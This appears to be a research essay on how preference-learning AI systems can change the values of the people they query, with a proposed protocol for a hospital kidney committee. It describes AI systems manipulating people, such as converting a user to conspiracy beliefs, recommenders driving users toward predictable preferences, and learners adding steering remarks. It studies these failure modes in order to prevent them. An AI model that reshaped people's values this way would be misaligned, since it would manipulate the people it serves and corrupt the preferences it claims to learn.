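An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function that scores what happens. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores depending on her state, and the AI's actions can change that state.

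In their example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he then scores each further one +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 and the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. Three rounds of conspiracy theories then total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Bob's initial preference is not to see conspiracy theories even if he becomes a believer, while as a believer he would want to see them even if he stopped believing, so no way of behaving is best by both standards.

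We can't dismiss the believer's opinion just because the AI produced it. The same numbers could apply to swimming lessons for someone who dreads the first one and loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Somebody therefore has to judge which changes are legitimate, and can't work that out from the model.

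They compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when people's values can change.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI locks in her old values, or leads her into a life she comes to hate |
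| Natural shifts reward | The people she might have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on those values, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI mustn't alter how she changes | Often the AI can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | The AI favors clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designers consider right | The designers may choose badly, and the AI may lead her away from that version |
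| ParetoUD | Every version of her | Often the AI can only do nothing |

Scoring everything by the person's initial values means the AI gains nothing just from making her easier to please. This protects Bob if he starts out as a skeptic. But if he starts out as a believer, the AI keeps him that way, and converts him back if he ever has doubts. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he gives every day a negative score.

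Making the AI plan only one step ahead also protects Bob, because converting him brings no reward until the third step. But clickbait pleases people immediately and disappoints them later, so such an AI will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

The researchers' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. Every version of the person must consider the AI's behavior at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Today's Bob objects to any conspiracy theory, so the AI has to leave him alone. It would have to withhold the swimming lessons for the same reason.

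So the objectives either allow influence that seems wrong or rule out nearly all influence, including some that people would later be glad of. Better data about people wouldn't fix this, since the analysis already assumes that the AI knows the reward function of every version of a person and how its actions change them. Meta-preferences might help, but the model has no direct way to express them. Its reward functions score events. For Bob to object to the conversion itself, they would have to score changes from one reward function to another.

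The kidney learner faces the same awkward choice. If it counts only the woman's final values, it accepts whatever she believes after the interview, including beliefs she got from a leading question. If it counts only her initial values, it keeps giving weight to dependents even after she has thought it over and decided that the rule is unfair. A learner that followed ParetoUD would ask a question only if she would prefer that to silence under both her initial and her final values. But the hospital still has to give the kidney to somebody if the learner asks nothing, so doing nothing is a less sensible fallback here than it is for an AI that recommends videos.

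## How can questions be chosen to limit their influence?

Designers can reduce a question's influence, though not remove it entirely. They can stop rewarding the AI for influencing people, measure how much its questions do so, and make it give up some information to avoid it. They can also let people check what the AI has concluded about them. Designers have to decide separately how much influence to accept, because the data can't determine that.

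### Scoring what she valued before the question

A learner should score a query by how much it expects the answer to reveal about what the person valued beforehand:

gain = H(answer) − H(answer, given what she valued before the query)

Suppose half of a group puts dependents first and half puts life-years first. The learner can ask a clean-split question in two versions. The plain version leaves people's values alone. The other adds a remark that converts one in five of the dependents-first people to life-years before they answer. (The numbers are invented.)

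| | Plain version | Version with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in uncertainty about what she values now | 0.53 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Information about what she valued before | 0.53 bits | 0.33 bits |

The remark makes people more alike, so the learner becomes slightly more certain of what they value now. But it also makes their answers weaker evidence of what they valued before, because 26 percent of the people who initially put dependents first now give the life-years answer, up from 10 percent. A learner will therefore add the remark if it maximizes the top row and omit it if it maximizes the bottom row.

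This only works if somebody has measured the conversion rate. If the learner assumes that questions don't change people, both versions score 0.53. The rule also includes no penalty for influence. If the only harmless alternative provides 0.30 bits, the learner will still choose the version that converts people.

A learner's score for asking a question shouldn't depend on which answer comes back. Suppose the learner is already 90 percent sure that the woman on the kidney committee puts life-years first, and it asks her another clean-split question. The expected answer would lower its uncertainty by 0.37 bits, and the surprising answer would raise it by 0.53. A learner scored on the actual change would therefore get 0.9 bits more if she confirmed its guess. The average reduction, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.21 bits, and the learner can calculate it before she answers. Designers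 should use this average as the score, compute it with a frozen model, and not change it after the answer arrives. They should also make sure that the reward for the system that picks questions doesn't depend on how the kidney allocation turns out.

Later training on whole conversations can still reward steering, and an AI can still gain by disguising the options, so designers should rule out both. Emmons and colleagues' result on two-way messages suggests that an AI loses little by asking openly when communication is easy.

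### Asking what she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a more general way to put the conclusion outside the learner's control, which they explain with a goal in an envelope. If a system has to pursue the goal that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't affect what the goal is. If it has to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If it has to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about that goal by doing so.

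They turn this into a procedure that works for any learning process:

1. The designer picks a default way of behaving, which the learner may never actually follow.
2. For each world the learner considers possible, it works out what answers the default would have produced and which reward function it would have learned from them.
3. It treats that reward function as the correct one in that world.
4. Its real questions then serve only as evidence about which world it is in.

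As a formula, for any one world:

chance that a reward function is correct = sum over histories of (chance of the history under the default) × (chance of learning that reward function from it)

They tested this construction on the simulated child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. By default, the child would walk straight to the mother, so the correct goal was whatever she would say. The table compares the program that used the construction with the ordinary one. Both are scored against the mother's answer.

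| What the parents would say | Ordinary program | Counterfactual program |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but the same one | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother's answer was known in advance to be "banker", the program went straight to the money without visiting her. When both parents would say "doctor", it fetched the stethoscope instead of avoiding the parents. When their answers were independent, it went to ask the mother, although the father was nearer.

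The comparison favors the counterfactual program because the researchers judged both programs by the parent the default selected. If the default had led to the father, the counterfactual program would have fetched the stethoscope in the top row. The construction therefore stops the learner from choosing its own goal, but the designer must still choose whose answer counts and when.

For the kidney committee, the default could be a plain printed questionnaire. The learner would try to estimate how the woman would have answered if she had received only that. After a long interview, nobody can observe those answers, so the learner would need an accurate model of how its own questions had changed her. A simpler method is to give her the questionnaire first and seal her answers. This uses up some of her patience on questions that weren't chosen for her, and it makes the questionnaire's wording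 the standard. It also ignores any views she revises on reflection, so the sealed answers work better as a record for comparison than as a final statement of her values.

### Checks inside the interview

Some checks need only a few extra questions or a different screen.

| Check | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions among the active ones | A change on a topic the learner considers settled | Many random pairs are uninformative |
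| Early questions again near the end | Whether her answers have moved | In one person, a shift looks like noise |
| Both orders, for patients and for questions | The effect of position and of earlier questions | It takes many people |
| A no-opinion button | Whether she has a view to report | The button itself changes the answers |

The random questions also test the learner's predictions fairly, because the learner didn't choose them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose diagnostics for human ratings that include repeating questions and varying their wording.

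Ghafouri and colleagues also cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The committee member should probably have separate buttons for saying that both patients have equally strong claims and that she has no opinion. Only the first gives the learner information about her weights, so the learner shouldn't treat the second as a tie. It also shouldn't keep rewording the question until she picks someone.

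The effect of question order is harder to check, because people who have answered the questions once can't answer them fresh in another order. Researchers therefore have to give different people different orders. Only the first question is free of influence from the others, so if each of 24 questions comes first equally often, only one person in 24 answers a given question without that influence.

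The number of people needed depends mostly on how small a shift the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that give a particular answer. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift. Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1,560 people per group, and detecting one from 50 to 60 percent takes about 385. Researchers would need about 9,240 people to compare opening answers with later ones for all 24 questions, even to detect 10-point shifts.

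### When one question affects the next

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test two treatments on the same patient. The main danger is carry-over, when the effect of the first treatment lasts into the period when the second is tested. In a crossover trial, half of the participants get treatment A and then B, and the rest get them in the opposite order. Each person serves as their own comparison. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) reports that a crossover trial can be as precise as a trial with separate groups while using half as many people or fewer.

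Suppose active questions make people 10 percentage points more likely to favor life-years, and half of that effect lasts into the next session. The table shows the share favoring life-years at the end of each session.

| Order | Session 1 | Session 2 | Active minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, then random | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Random, then active | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The average difference is 7.5 points, which understates the true effect by a quarter. If the whole effect lasted, the average would be 5. The more permanent a shift is, the smaller it looks in a crossover trial, so the design is poor at detecting value shifts. Li and colleagues give the similar example of a vaccine, which permanently changes the patient. Crossover trials suit effects that fade, such as tiredness or a wording that sways people only while they are reading it.

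Li and colleagues warn that researchers bias their result if they test for carry-over and keep only the data from the first session when the test finds any. The test is more likely to report carry-over when the groups happened to differ by chance in the first session, and the researcher then relies on the data from that session.

The usual remedy is to wait between sessions until the effect has worn off. Nobody knows how long that takes for psychological effects, according to *Advancing movement and physical literacy earlier (AMPLE) program for promoting physical literacy*, the plan for a trial with young children. The plan sets a six-week wait after a three-week program. Estimating carry-over for one individual is even harder. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, on single-patient trials, explains that carry-over shows up only after a switch between treatments, so a few switches provide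 very little data.

The Solomon four-group design is better at detecting lasting effects. Researchers randomly decide who answers questions at the start and, separately, who receives the treatment. Everyone answers questions at the end. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviews ten such studies. One tested whether training Norwegian students to teach their peers about sex affected the students' own condom use. Here are the shares of students who, six months later, had used a condom the last time they had sex.

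| | Training | No training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered an 80-item questionnaire first | 70% | 51% |
| No questionnaire first | 43% | 52% |

The questionnaire made no difference by itself, and the training seemed to help only the students who had filled it in. According to the study, this was because the questions had made them reflect on their own behavior. If everyone had been given the questionnaire, the results would have shown a 19-point benefit but not that it seemed to depend on the questionnaire. However, the group with training and no questionnaire had only 49 people, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after 12 months.

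Most of the other studies found no such interaction, and McCambridge and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. Political scientists have better data. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found that asking for people's opinions before an experiment as well as after it makes the results much more precise and doesn't bias them. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) varied the design of six classic experiments, with 13,163 people, and found that asking beforehand slightly weakened the effects. These results are reassuring about the sealed questionnaire, but they are less informative about a long run of difficult questions chosen for one person.

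A Solomon design needs many participants to show whether the opening questions change the effect of the interview. This interaction is a difference between two differences, so detecting one of 5 points takes about 3,100 people in each of the four groups. The usual analysis, which *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* follows, tests for the interaction and, if it finds none, estimates the treatment's effect from all four groups. In a small study, failing to find an interaction is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

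### Paying for influence with information

Once researchers have an estimate of how far a query shifts people, the learner can subtract it from the query's score:

score = information − λ × shift

Information is measured in bits. Shift is the share of people whose later answer to a fixed test question changes because of the query, so 0.12 means 12 people in 100. The designer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how many bits to subtract for a given shift. In this example, the learner can ask the committee member to compare two patients and explain her choice, to compare them without explaining, or to compare a much easier pair. The numbers are again invented.

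| Query | Information | Shift | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reasons | 0.53 | 0.12 | **0.41** | 0.17 | −0.91 |
| Comparison alone | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.32 | **0.26** | −0.01 |
| Easy comparison | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |

The learner asks for reasons if λ is below 2, for the comparison alone if λ is between 2 and about 8.3, and about the easy pair if λ is higher.

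Experiments can estimate the information and the shift, but not λ, because λ is how much information a designer would give up to avoid influencing someone, not a fact about the person or the question. At λ = 3, the designer would give up 0.03 bits to keep one more person in 100 from changing her answer. Two designers could agree on every number in the table and on everything people will say, yet choose different values of λ, and no observation could show that either was wrong.

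If accuracy were all that mattered, the designer could choose λ by testing several settings on simulated people and keeping the one that gave the best estimates of what they valued before the interview. But this method counts influence only when it makes those estimates less accurate. If the final question changed everyone's mind just after they answered it, that influence would not be counted.

The designer could ask the committee member how much influence she would accept. She has the strongest claim to decide this, although she may never have thought about it, and patients also have a stake in the result. The designer could also compute the kidney policy at several values of λ. If they all lead to the same policy, the choice among them matters less.

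A more practical weakness is that the shifts are hard to estimate. Detecting a 3-point shift takes about 4,350 people per group. The simplified kidney example has 3,160 possible pairs, so testing each one for even a larger, 5-point shift would take almost five million people. Researchers would have to estimate shifts for broad types of question instead. If the learner then picks the type with the lowest estimated influence, it will tend to pick one whose influence the researchers have underestimated.

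Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence instead of penalizing it. They compare a person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a student, a human tutor. They cap the difference at each step and the sum of the differences over all steps. With a cap of 5 points per question, the learner couldn't ask for reasons in the example above, however informative they might be.

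Their formula has some odd results. The sum counts a lasting shift again at every later step, so a 3-point shift from the first of 10 questions would use up 30 points of the budget, while the same shift from the last question would use up 3. A learner could save budget by asking its most influential questions last, which wouldn't help the person. The formula also compares averages, so a question that is equally likely to push her in either direction counts as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments, and they leave the choice of caps and baseline to whoever builds the system.

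### Estimating shifts before asking

Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, have a similar problem, and they have far more data. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating a system's influence before anyone uses it:

1. Train a model on records of what earlier systems showed people and what they chose, so that it learns to predict how preferences change.
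2. Use it to simulate how people's preferences would develop under the new system.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers trust.
4. Train the new system to keep people close to those.

They used two rough stand-ins for safe shifts: no change from a person's initial preferences, and the change that would follow from random recommendations, which they call natural. The new system's score was the sum of how much people would value its recommendations under their preferences at the time, their initial preferences and their natural preferences. The table compares it with a system scored only on preferences at the time. Both systems learned by trial and error on simulated people.

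| Value of the recommendations, by | Ordinary system | System with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary system drove almost everyone toward the same preferences, because people with those preferences were more predictable and easier to please. Judged by users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30 percent, though the paper calls the reduction slight. Comparing the systems by the total favors the new one, because it was trained to maximize that total.

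Those results relied on the true rules for how the simulated people changed. When the researchers trained and judged the systems using only their learned model, the model still ranked the two systems correctly. But it gave the ordinary system a total of 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, greatly underestimating the harm. A designer could use such a model to decide which of two systems is safer, but shouldn't rely on it to establish that either is safe enough.

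*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) supports the general approach. In its mathematical model, the best recommendations differ greatly depending on whether the designer accounts for changes in preferences. But Carroll and colleagues (2024) argued that judging a system by people's natural preferences can still reward unwanted influence.

To apply this method to questions, researchers would use information in place of engagement and random questions in place of random recommendations. They would also need records of what people said weeks after different interviews, which companies that collect human ratings rarely have.

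### Telling her, showing her and asking again

Disclosure makes influence less covert but may not weaken it. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in people's attitudes. Disclosure can still help correct a likely misunderstanding. An active learner asks the most questions where its estimates are least certain, so the committee member may get many questions about dependents and conclude that the hospital thinks dependents matter most. Designers can explain on the screen why the topic keeps coming up.

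Letting her review the learner's conclusions can catch mistakes, such as a weight with the wrong sign, but it can also create new ones. People in Wu's experiment defended AI replies they had rejected, so she might well accept a wrong summary of her values. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which describes a tool that helps people say what they want in their feeds, observes that suggestions shape the preferences people end up with. It recommends presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people express preferences they aren't sure about.

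A stricter review would show her two summaries, one that fits her answers and one that doesn't, and ask which is hers. If she can't tell, her approval of the right one would have been weak evidence that it was accurate. The learner should do this only after its last question, so that the summaries can't affect the answers.

The person being questioned may also want a say in how the AI asks. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that people began to develop preferences about this as they gained experience with software that questioned them, though the follow-up study had only three participants. Giving people this control seems considerate, but always choosing quick ratings over comparisons may change the weights they end up with.

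Asking the same questions again some weeks later can show whether a change has lasted. A control group has to answer them too, because people's answers drift anyway. But a lasting change isn't necessarily a good one. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has locked someone into a set of preferences, she may confirm them each time it asks. Kanwal and Tran's test of whether a person endorses her development has the same weakness, because it relies on the preferences she has at the end.

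### A proposal for the kidney committee

The following protocol combines these remedies. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. The numbers are starting points.

1. **Fix the rules.** The hospital and patients' representatives decide which features to include, how to word the questions, what λ should be and when to stop. The learner's task is to estimate what each member valued before the interview. A language model can suggest wordings in advance, but people check them and the model doesn't improvise.
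2. **Run a pilot with the public.** Recruit about 1,925 people, so that 1,540 remain if a fifth drop out. Assign them at random to four groups, with or without opening questions and with or without the interview. Ask a random half of those interviewed to explain each choice. Everyone answers the same six test questions four weeks later.
3. **Seal a baseline.** Each committee member answers those six questions before the learner asks anything. They should be hard choices in plain wording, with separate buttons for "equally strong claims" and "no opinion".
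4. **Interview her.** Ask 18 more questions, of which 12 are active, four are random and two repeat earlier ones with the patients' positions swapped. The learner picks the active ones by information minus λ times shift, with the shifts estimated from the pilot. That makes 24 questions in all, about as many as people can answer attentively.
5. **Ask for her reasons last.** Explaining a choice can change it, so she does this once the comparisons are over, unless the pilot shows that it is harmless.
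6. **Let her review the result.** She tries to pick out her own summary from two, and then corrects it. The hospital stores her corrections next to the original estimate and doesn't overwrite it.
7. **Ask again after four weeks.** She answers the six baseline questions before seeing her summary or her earlier answers.

With 385 people in each group, the pilot could detect a 10-point difference between any two groups. It could detect an overall interview effect of about 7 points but would probably miss an interaction smaller than 14 points. Members of the public may also be easier or harder to influence than hospital committee members.

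The committee is too small for statistics of this kind, so the hospital has to interpret each member's answers cautiously. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, two answers from the same person to the same hard choice differed about one time in five. At that rate, a member would change about one of her six answers by chance, and roughly one member in 10 would change three or more.

| Her answers after four weeks | Possible explanation | What the hospital does |
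|---|---|---|
| Zero to two differ from the baseline | Noise | Uses the estimate, with its margin of error |
| Three or more differ, in no clear direction | Weak preferences | Widens the margin of error |
| Three or more differ, all toward the same feature | A value shift | Shows her both sets of answers and the questions in between, and asks which set to use |

If she prefers her new answers, she is judging them by values that the interview may have given her. The hospital can't avoid this problem by consulting her earlier self, who hadn't yet heard the questions. But it can compute an allocation policy from each set of answers and check whether any patients would be treated differently. If so, the committee should discuss those cases openly before either policy takes effect.
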